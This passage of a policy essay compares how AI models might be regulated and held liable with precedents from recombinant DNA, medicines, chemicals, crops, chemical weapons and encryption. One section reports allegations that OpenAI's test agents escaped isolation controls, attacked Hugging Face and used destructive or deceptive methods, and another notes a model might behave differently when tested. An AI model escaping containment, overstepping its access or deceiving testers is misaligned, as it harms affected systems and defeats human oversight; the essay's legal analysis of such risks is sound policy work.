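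Withdrawing a model can also hurt people who depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. The model was only 15 months old but already hard to withdraw, which fits Collingridge's argument that technologies become harder to control once they are widely used.

### When nobody can take the model back

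If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering GPT-4o, it could have released a better version and asked people to switch, but anyone could have kept the old one. After release, the developer of an open-weight model can still publish a warning, supply a fix and ask websites to stop hosting the faulty version. Companies that use the model honestly will often install the fix, but someone who wants to misuse the old version has no reason to.

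Withdrawing a model can achieve little once other people have copies, as happened with the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported finding child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, the source of the model's training images, and recommended that people stop distributing versions without safeguards. In August 2024, when the model had been public for almost two years, the company Runway removed its copy from Hugging Face, but other people's copies remained online.

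Does this justify a heavier duty before release? Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a model has a hidden fault that does €10 million of harm a month. A hosted model's developer finds the fault and withdraws the model after two months. An open-weight model goes on doing harm for three years, until people lose interest in it. A test that costs €1 million would reveal the fault half the time:

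| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm if the fault exists | €20 million | €360 million |
| Expected harm without the test | €0.4 million | €7.2 million |
| Expected harm that the test prevents | €0.2 million | €3.6 million |
| Is the €1 million test worth it? | No | Yes |

The fault is equally likely in both cases and does the same amount of harm each month, so the difference comes entirely from how long the harm lasts. The fact that a developer cannot recall published weights is therefore a good reason to require more testing before publication.

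But the calculation assumes that people could not do the same harm without this model. If a similar open model were already available, publishing this one might add only a tenth of the harm. The test would then prevent €0.36 million of expected harm and would not be worth its cost. Researchers call this added harm the marginal risk, and it is central to the case for openness. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights, but recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks.

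Openness also has large benefits. Researchers can study an open model's inner workings without the developer's permission, and they can repeat each other's experiments on exactly the same version. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Because the developer can't recall an open model, users can also keep a version they rely on, which GPT-4o's users could not.

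A reasonable rule would require the developer to modify the model as an attacker might, test it, and compare the result with what people can already get. OpenAI did roughly this before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. Even this version was weaker than o3, a hosted model OpenAI already sold, and added little to what other open models could do. Such tests are feasible for OpenAI but would be a heavy burden for a university, so governments could help pay for them or share results from tests of similar models.

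### Liability for what nobody could know

A developer that has done all of this may still release a model that hurts someone. In negligence law, the victim usually has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm. The developer need not have foreseen the exact chain of events. Foreseeability is harder to judge for a general-purpose model because, as Wang and colleagues point out, the people who build a base model may not know how or why others will fine-tune it.

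Product liability is stricter, because even a careful manufacturer can be liable for a defective product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software, including AI. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injuries, medically recognised psychological harm and damage to private property. A company like Hugging Face could not use the directive after a break-in, and neither could someone unfairly rejected for a job because of a model's output.

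The directive keeps the development-risk defence. A manufacturer escapes liability if the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, so its own ignorance is no excuse. In a 1997 case on the older directive, the European Court of Justice held that such knowledge defeats the defence only if it was accessible. Its Advocate General gave the example of a study published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal, which a European manufacturer could hardly be expected to have read.

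In 2001, an English court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus, but at first no test could identify which bags. The judge refused the defence because the risk was known, even if nobody could detect it in a particular bag.

By the same reasoning, a developer that knows language models invent facts could not defend itself by showing that no test would have predicted a particular false answer. It would have a much better defence if no one had suspected the danger, as with CFCs in 1960. The defence therefore covers what the European Environment Agency calls ignorance, but not what it calls uncertainty.

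The defence encourages innovation, since insurers can hardly price a risk that nobody has imagined. It also leaves an injured person to bear the loss, even though the developer may have profited from the model. This seems particularly unfair if it kept outside researchers away from the model, because the developer's secrecy may be why nobody knew about the defect.

Under the old directive, Finland and Luxembourg removed the defence for all products, and Spain removed it for food and medicines. The new directive lets member states keep such rules or, if the public interest justifies it, add new ones for specific types of product. A member state could therefore make AI developers liable even for unknowable defects.

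The new directive also changes the date for judging what people could have known. When a product remains under the manufacturer's control after release, the defence must hold for the whole period of control. If researchers discover a defect in a hosted model a year after release and the developer leaves it in place, the developer cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could have known about it at release. The ability to supply updates also counts as control, so the same may apply to some developers of open-weight models. But under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer should not be liable for harm caused by an owner's failure to install a safety update.

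Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can still be liable for the result.

### The duty to warn

American law has a separate duty for dangers that a seller discovers after the sale. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, says that a reasonable seller would give a warning if four conditions hold:

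1. The seller knows, or reasonably should know, that the product poses a substantial risk.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
3. The seller can communicate the warning effectively, and people can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

The test for whether a developer must warn users after release resembles a small proportionality test. Two of its conditions are that the developer can identify users and can reach them. A hosted model easily meets both, because the developer has its customers' accounts and can put a message on their screens within hours. The developer of an open-weight model may not know who has a copy. It can post a notice where people download the model, which costs almost nothing, but many users will never see it.

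A developer could also owe a duty once someone warns it about a particular user. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a lawsuit by a woman who says she reported a user's abuse to OpenAI. According to her complaint, OpenAI called the report "extremely serious and troubling" but took no further action. Police later arrested the user, who faced charges that included communicating bomb threats. If her account is accurate, OpenAI could not say after her report that the danger was unknown, whatever it knew when it released the model.

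Another suit against OpenAI includes a claim of failure to warn, and the law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the suit's claims as untested theories. Courts still have to decide how far product law applies to a chatbot's words. States have also begun to sue. Florida was the first, in June 2026, and its claims include negligence, strict liability and public nuisance (National Law Review, 2026).

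### What California says OpenAI should have foreseen

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 because the company's agents had escaped from a test in July and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". These are the state's main reasons:

1. OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.
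2. It knew that its models could hack and that they sometimes used destructive or deceptive methods to finish a task.
3. It removed safeguards from the models for testing and ran them in an environment with exploitable flaws.
4. In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped.

No court has yet ruled on these allegations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet, and said it was strengthening its test environments and monitoring.

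The fourth reason is the most damaging if the state can prove it, because it depends only on whether OpenAI responded to evidence it already had, not on what it could have predicted before the tests began. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

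California wants the court to make OpenAI stop the alleged practices, repay money and give up any profits from them. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation by both, the penalty would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. The penalty could be far larger if the court counted a violation for each customer whom OpenAI misled about its safety practices. Orders to change those practices may matter more than either penalty.

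If a company's public warnings count against it in court, its lawyers may advise it to publish fewer of them. The EU has tried to reduce this problem for incident reports. The Commission says that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal notes. California's courts could similarly give more weight to what OpenAI did about the danger than to its warnings.

The complaint also alleges that OpenAI knew its models "do not behave predictably". A company that knows it cannot predict a model has a reason to contain it well, so unpredictability counts against the company instead of serving as its usual defence. Taken too far, this argument would make every harm from every model foreseeable. It is much more convincing when the harm is a hack, as it was here, and the company had removed safeguards from models it knew could hack.

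## How were other technologies with unknown uses regulated?

Governments have often had to write rules for a technology before anyone knew how people would use it or what harm it might cause. They tied those rules to much the same things that legislators now consider for AI, such as a product's purpose, production volume, measurable properties or stage of testing. Some rules became lighter as evidence came in, while others became much stricter, sometimes after a disaster.

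### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to take a gene from one species and insert it into a bacterium, which copies the gene whenever it divides. Nobody knew whether this could accidentally turn a harmless bacterium into one that caused disease. In 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments. In February 1975, about 150 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what to do next.

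The conference recommended going ahead with most of the work, using containment that matched the estimated risk as closely as possible. This was a risk-proportionate duty. The participants admitted that their first estimates would be largely intuitive, so they wanted to start with strong protection and adjust it as they learned more.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, turned this advice into guidelines in 1976. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes their two containment scales. Physical containment ran from P1, an ordinary hospital laboratory, to P4, where scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. At EK1, scientists used K-12, a laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*. At the higher levels, they used weakened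 versions that would probably die outside the laboratory, for example because sunlight harmed them.

The required level of containment depended on the type of experiment. The Asilomar participants had wanted more containment for DNA from monkeys than for DNA from frogs, because monkey DNA was more likely to contain a hidden virus that could infect people. A scientist could look up the rule for an experiment without estimating the probability of an epidemic.

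In June 1977, experts at a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the *E. coli* strain K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it dangerous. NIH lowered many of the requirements for recombinant DNA research in December 1978. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, reports that NIH relaxed the rules for K-12 in January 1980 and exempted it in July 1981. About 80 percent of studies used this strain, so most of the research became exempt within about five years of the first guidelines.

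In April 1981, before that exemption, NIH's advisory committee discussed a proposal by two scientists to make the guidelines voluntary. In February 1982, it voted 17 to 3 to keep them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. The K-12 exemption still does not cover DNA from the most dangerous groups of pathogens, according to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026).

Talbot reports that by 1983 scientists had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. This is weaker evidence for relaxing the rules than it sounds, because containment may have prevented harm. The Falmouth finding was more useful because it concerned the bacterium itself and would still apply if the bacterium escaped. NIH also paid for experiments to measure the risks. The Asilomar participants had asked for such research because molecular biologists seldom studied how bacteria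 survive in the wild.

People sometimes cite Asilomar as a success for early action on a new technology. *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), from the AI safety institute MIRI, examined whether that account is accurate and what lessons it offers for AI. One difference from AI is that most laboratories used the same bacterium, K-12, so a single finding could justify relaxing most of the rules. AI developers replace their models every few months, and evidence that one model is safe applies less to the next. K-12 also could not behave differently because it was being tested, as an AI model might. The biologists were mainly worried about accidents, and their plan did not have to cover millions of customers, some of whom would try to misuse the bacteria.

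NIH could enforce its guidelines on recombinant DNA by controlling grants, but it had no such power over private companies. Congress passed none of the 16 bills on recombinant DNA that its members introduced in 1977, but many companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. The leading AI developers do not depend on research grants, so a regulator would need some other power over them.

### Medicines

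A company developing a medicine usually knows what the medicine is for but not all its side effects. Regulators therefore tie the company's duties to the stage of testing. A phase 1 trial typically involves fewer than 100 people and is used to find safe doses. Phase 2 involves up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 up to about 3,000. The company needs acceptable results at each phase before it moves to the next.

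A side effect that harms one patient in 10,000 will probably not appear in a trial of 3,000, so companies must keep monitoring medicines after approval. In the EU, the standard schedule requires a safety report every six months for the first two years on the market, then every year for two years, and then every three years. The duty becomes lighter as experience with the medicine grows, unless the regulator sees a reason for more frequent reports.

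The painkiller Vioxx shows why reports from doctors are not enough. Merck began selling it in 1999, and tens of millions of people took it. In 2004, a trial of about 2,600 patients tested whether it could also prevent bowel growths. Patients on Vioxx had about twice as many heart attacks, strokes and similar events as those on a placebo, and Merck withdrew the drug.

Heart attacks are common, so a doctor whose patient had one would have had little reason to blame a painkiller. The trial revealed the problem because it had a comparison group. AI developers could have the same difficulty detecting harms such as loneliness or depression. Some of a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users would become depressed without it, so developers cannot tell from a count of complaints whether the chatbot caused any cases.

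Once a medicine is on the market, doctors may prescribe it "off label", meaning for a purpose the regulator has not approved. Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that off-label uses made up about a fifth of American prescriptions for common drugs, and that nearly three-quarters of these had little or no scientific support. The manufacturer has to test the uses it advertises, and doctors are responsible for off-label uses.

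Off-label prescribing resembles customers using a general chatbot for hiring when its provider never offered it for that purpose. The main difference is that patients get the drug through a doctor, who has years of training and can lose a licence for careless prescribing, while people can use a chatbot without going through anyone with similar training.

A drug also stays the same from one trial to the next, whereas new software can greatly improve a finished model. And drug trials take years, so most AI models would be obsolete before the trials ended.

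### Chemicals

Before 2007, European law was strict about new chemicals and lenient about old ones. Companies could keep selling more than 100,000 substances that had been on the market by 1981, usually without testing them. Governments had chosen only about 140 of these for detailed assessment.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 1907/2006* (2006), known as REACH, changed this. One of its articles has the heading "No data, no market". A company must register any covered substance that it makes or imports in quantities of at least one tonne a year, and it must supply more information as the quantity grows:

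| Tonnes a year, per company | Examples of what the company must add |
|---|---|
| 1 | Physical properties, tests for skin irritation and tests on water fleas and algae |
| 10 | A 28-day animal study, a test on fish and a chemical safety report |
| 100 | A proposal for a 90-day animal study and for tests of harm to unborn young |
| 1,000 | A proposal for further studies of reproduction and, in some cases, cancer |

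HSENI, Northern Ireland's workplace safety regulator, notes that the requirements are cumulative, so each level adds to the ones below it. At the two highest levels, companies must propose the most expensive tests before running them, so that the European Chemicals Agency can stop unnecessary animal studies. At the lowest level, companies need the full set of data on an older substance only if there are signs it may be hazardous.

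The European Parliament and Council give two reasons in the preamble for using tonnes. The volume indicates how much people and the environment may be exposed to the substance, and a company that sells more can better afford the tests.

However, volume doesn't measure how poisonous a substance is. The legislators partly corrected for this when they set deadlines for registering older substances. The Cyprus Ministry of Labour's *What applies after 31.5.2018* lists the substances that companies had to register by the first deadline, in November 2010. They included anything sold at 1,000 tonnes or more, but also known carcinogens above one tonne. Quantity decided the order for substances with no known danger.

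The threshold also applies to each company separately. If ten companies each import 0.9 tonnes of a substance, 9 tonnes enter the EU and nobody has to register it. Similarly, ten companies could each modify an AI model slightly without any of them becoming its provider.

REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, has a useful way of dealing with unknown uses. A manufacturer that has to prepare a safety assessment must cover its own uses of the substance and any use a customer asks it to include. A customer that wants to keep its use secret generally has to assess the risks itself. An AI law could give business customers the same choice between telling the developer how they use a model and doing their own assessment. But this would not help with criminals, who would do neither.

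Tonnage is an imperfect precedent for compute thresholds because tonnes measure exposure, whereas training computation roughly measures ability. The closest AI equivalent of tonnage is the number of users. But a chemical company usually takes years to go from 1 tonne to 1,000, which gives it time to do the next set of tests, while a new model in a popular chatbot can reach hundreds of millions of people within days.

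### Genetically modified crops

When companies began to create genetically modified crops, nobody knew whether the plants would breed with wild relatives, harm insects or grow where no one had planted them. The EU's Directive 2001/18/EC deals with this by having companies release crops in steps. A company might start in a greenhouse, move to small field trials and then plant on a larger scale, but only if the earlier steps suggest that the next one is safe. Permission to sell a crop initially lasts at most ten years, and the company has to monitor the crop's effects.

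The duty applies only to plants made with certain techniques. For decades, breeders had exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and kept the useful plants. The directive exempts this method, called mutagenesis, because of its long safety record. Yet it can change many genes in unknown places, while genetic engineering may insert only one gene.

As a result, two plants with the same new trait can face very different rules. A company that inserts a gene to make oilseed rape tolerate a weedkiller needs a full risk assessment under the directive, but one that gets the same tolerance through random mutation, as in BASF's Clearfield oilseed rape, needs none. Farmers may spray more weedkiller on either crop, so the exemption does not address one of the main environmental concerns.

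Gene editing made the distinction harder to defend. In 2018, the European Court of Justice ruled that mutagenesis techniques developed since the directive were not exempt. The strict rules therefore applied to a plant with one precise edit but not to one with thousands of random mutations from older techniques.

The EU changed its rules for gene-edited plants in June 2026. *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) explains that the new regulation creates a simpler procedure for edited plants that are equivalent to conventional ones. More heavily edited plants remain under the existing rules, with some adaptations. The European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) describes this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of by how breeders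 made them. At Parliament's request, plants edited to tolerate weedkillers or produce insecticides do not qualify for the simpler procedure. The new rules start to apply about two years after their publication.

Training computation, like a breeding technique, describes how a product was made. The reform suggests that legislators should move towards regulating the result when they can measure it. Laboratories can measure changes to a plant by reading its genome, but nobody can yet list everything a model can do by examining its weights.

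Field trials also give regulators more control than most AI releases do. Each trial takes place in a bounded area, and the growing season gives scientists months to observe the plants. The comparison is closer for open-weight models, because pollen and seeds, like copies of model weights, can spread until no one can collect them all.

### Chemical weapons

Many ordinary chemicals can kill people, so a treaty could not ban them all or list every one that someone might use as a weapon. Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention*, which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees, instead treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, research or medicine. This rule, called the general purpose criterion, also covers chemicals that nobody has invented yet.

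The type and quantity of the chemical must also fit the stated purpose, as the OPCW's *What Is A Chemical Weapon?* explains. For example, a waterworks can have tonnes of chlorine because it needs that much to disinfect drinking water. If a small research laboratory stored the same amount, inspectors would have good reason to doubt its explanation, without having to prove what its director intended.

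The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Chlorine is on none of them, although people have used it as a weapon in recent years, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. Using chlorine as a weapon is illegal, but nobody routinely inspects every factory that makes it.

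The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) schedules did not change between April 1997 and June 2020. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes long-standing published allegations that Soviet scientists had developed a new group of nerve agents, the novichoks. Governments took up the matter only after someone poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. A second poisoning that June killed a woman.

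In November 2019, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add five families of compounds, the novichoks and related substances, to the treaty's Schedule 1, Chemistry World reported. The change took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019). That was 27 months after the Salisbury attack, compared with about 11 months for the EU's ban on sexual deepfakes.

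The poisonings were already illegal because the general purpose criterion applied whether or not a chemical was listed. Kelle concludes that lists are a limited way to put such a general ban into practice, and recommends that governments reaffirm the criterion. But with the criterion alone, factories would not know what specifically to declare, and inspectors would not know where to look. The lists partly fill that gap.

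Applied to AI, a ban by purpose would cover anyone who uses a model to plan an attack, regardless of the model or method. It would place little burden on the developer, whose own purpose is almost always lawful. It may be more useful to check whether a customer's use is consistent with its stated purpose. If a customer says it needs a model to answer questions about restaurant menus and then asks thousands of questions about nerve agents, the developer of a hosted model can see that the requests do not fit the purpose, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot see the requests.

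### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. The same program can protect a bank's customers or a criminal gang, and the company that sells it cannot know in advance which will use it. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of strong encryption so that its intelligence agencies could read foreign messages.

The main trigger was the length of the key, measured in bits. An attacker can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys, so an *n*-bit key has 2ⁿ possibilities. The table shows how long it would take to try them all at a billion keys a second:

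| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 2.3 years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 10²² years |

From 1992, companies could fairly easily export certain software with 40-bit keys. They generally needed a licence to export anything stronger, so Netscape made one version of its web browser for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else.

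Faster computers soon made the limit too low to protect people who shopped online with export versions of software, because even students could break the encryption. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit Netscape message in about eight days using computers at several research institutions. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

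The US government allowed wider exports of 56-bit encryption at the end of 1998. In January 2000, it let companies export most consumer encryption of any strength after a technical review, though it had not found that strong encryption was harmless. Criminals and foreign governments could still use it, but they could also get it elsewhere. In 1999, a team at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. American companies were losing sales, and online commerce needed proper security.

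Supporters of encryption had also found a way around the rules, which covered software but not printed books. In 1995, MIT Press published the source code of the encryption program PGP as a book, which people abroad could scan and turn back into software.

The US export controls on encryption in the 1990s weakened security long after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still supported the weak encryption that the controls had required for exported products, and that attackers could trick browsers into using it. A temporary rule can leave lasting flaws if engineers build its requirements into their products.

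Encryption software resembles an open-weight model more closely than any of the physical products do, because both are files that anyone can copy. But key length is a far better measure of encryption's strength than training computation is of a model's capabilities. And a competent programmer can write strong encryption at home, while training a leading AI model still takes many expensive chips.

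### Which triggers were easy to avoid?

The six cases used different triggers, and their rules changed for different reasons:

| Technology | Main trigger | Direction of change | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Type of experiment | Relaxed | Evidence that the usual bacterium was harmless |
| Medicines | Stage of testing | Tightened | Drug disasters |
| Chemicals | Quantity, adjusted for known hazards | Tightened for old substances | Too little data on substances already in use |
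| Modified crops | Breeding technique | Strict, then partly relaxed | Gene editing made the distinction hard to defend |
| Chemical weapons | Purpose, plus a list for inspections | List extended | The Salisbury poisonings |
| Encryption | Key length | Relaxed | Foreign competition and online commerce |

A rule is easy to avoid when people can change the feature that triggers it and still get what they want. A breeder can produce a crop that tolerates weedkiller without inserting a gene, and a poisoner can choose a nerve agent that is not on a list. Importers can split a shipment among several companies. In each case, the rule may no longer apply even though the danger is the same.

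Key length was harder to avoid within a product, because a shorter key made the encryption weaker. Exporters who wanted strong encryption had to find a way around the border controls instead. Training computation falls somewhere in between, because better algorithms, distillation and later enhancements can make up for much of a reduction in it.

Purpose is the hardest trigger to avoid on paper, because murdering someone with a chemical is never a permitted purpose, but it is also the hardest for a regulator to observe. Stages are hard to avoid because a company must produce evidence to reach the next one. However, the company will lose customers to its rivals unless they face the same delay.

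### Do controls start strict and relax with evidence?

The regulation of recombinant DNA best supports the view that governments should start with strict rules because they can relax them later. Rules for medicines, by contrast, became stricter over time.

In 1937, an American company sold a liquid medicine that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The next year, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. This duty was fairly light. A company could sell the drug if the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not object within a set time, usually 60 days, and the company did not have to prove that the drug worked.

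In 1960, the drug company Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in West Germany. Frances Kelsey, who reviewed the application, kept returning it as incomplete and asked for more data after she became concerned about reports of nerve damage. In November 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects. About 10,000 children worldwide were born with such defects, but only 17 of the known cases were in the United States. Some of those occurred because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors for loosely supervised trials.

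Kelsey had suspected a different harm. Her demand for better data still protected thousands of families, because the delay gave people elsewhere time to discover the real danger. This is good evidence that a duty to supply information can protect against a harm that nobody has listed.

The FDA's delay in approving thalidomide is an uncomfortable precedent, because much of the crucial evidence came from injured children in other countries. If every country had waited without doing better tests, none of them would have learned about the birth defects. In 1962, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked, gave the FDA more control over trials and ended automatic approval.

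In 1998, the FDA approved thalidomide for a painful complication of leprosy, with compulsory measures to prevent pregnancy. Regulators could allow the drug because they now knew who was in danger and how to protect them.

Chemicals law also became stricter. The EU adopted REACH after a review of its four main chemicals laws found that it needed to do more to protect health and the environment. So regulation does not always start strict and then relax. Six well-known cases are too few to show which direction is more common, but they suggest that the direction depends on whether concern arises before or after products are sold. Biologists worried about recombinant DNA before anyone sold a product made with it, whereas thalidomide and thousands of industrial chemicals were already on sale when people learned about the danger.

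Chatbots resemble the second group, since hundreds of millions of people were using them before most AI rules applied. Legislators should therefore expect to tighten some rules as well as relax others, and companies will resist the tightening more.

The speed of revision also matters. From 1978, anyone could propose a change to the NIH guidelines. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a meeting, its committee discussed the proposal in public, and an official decided. NIH changed the guidelines about every three months for several years. By contrast, the chemical weapons schedules stayed the same for 23 years, and the EU took about 25 years to reform the directive's treatment of new breeding techniques.

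NIH could move quickly partly because it was setting conditions for grants, whereas a treaty needs many governments to agree. When the length of task that AI models can complete doubles in less than four months, a list that takes years to change will soon be out of date. Legislators could put general duties in a statute and let a regulator revise technical details through an open procedure like NIH's.

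### Things that are hard to copy

Most of these technologies are slow or costly to copy. Every tonne of a chemical takes raw materials and factory time to make. A company that withdraws a drug can stop making it, and patients soon use up the remaining tablets. Bacteria and seeds copy themselves, but only as fast as they grow, and somebody has to carry them. Regulators can therefore inspect factories, stop shipments and expect a recall to remove much of the danger.

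Encryption is the exception, and the US government largely gave up controlling it within a decade. Training a leading AI model, like making an industrial chemical, is slow and expensive and requires large amounts of specialised equipment. But once trained, the model resembles encryption software, because anyone with the file can copy it in hours at very little cost.

The physical precedents fit a hosted model fairly well, because its developer can still limit access, monitor use and withdraw the model. They fit best before release and are much less useful if someone steals or publishes the weights.

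In January 2025, the US government issued export controls on the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but exempted every model whose weights were already public. That May, before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind it.
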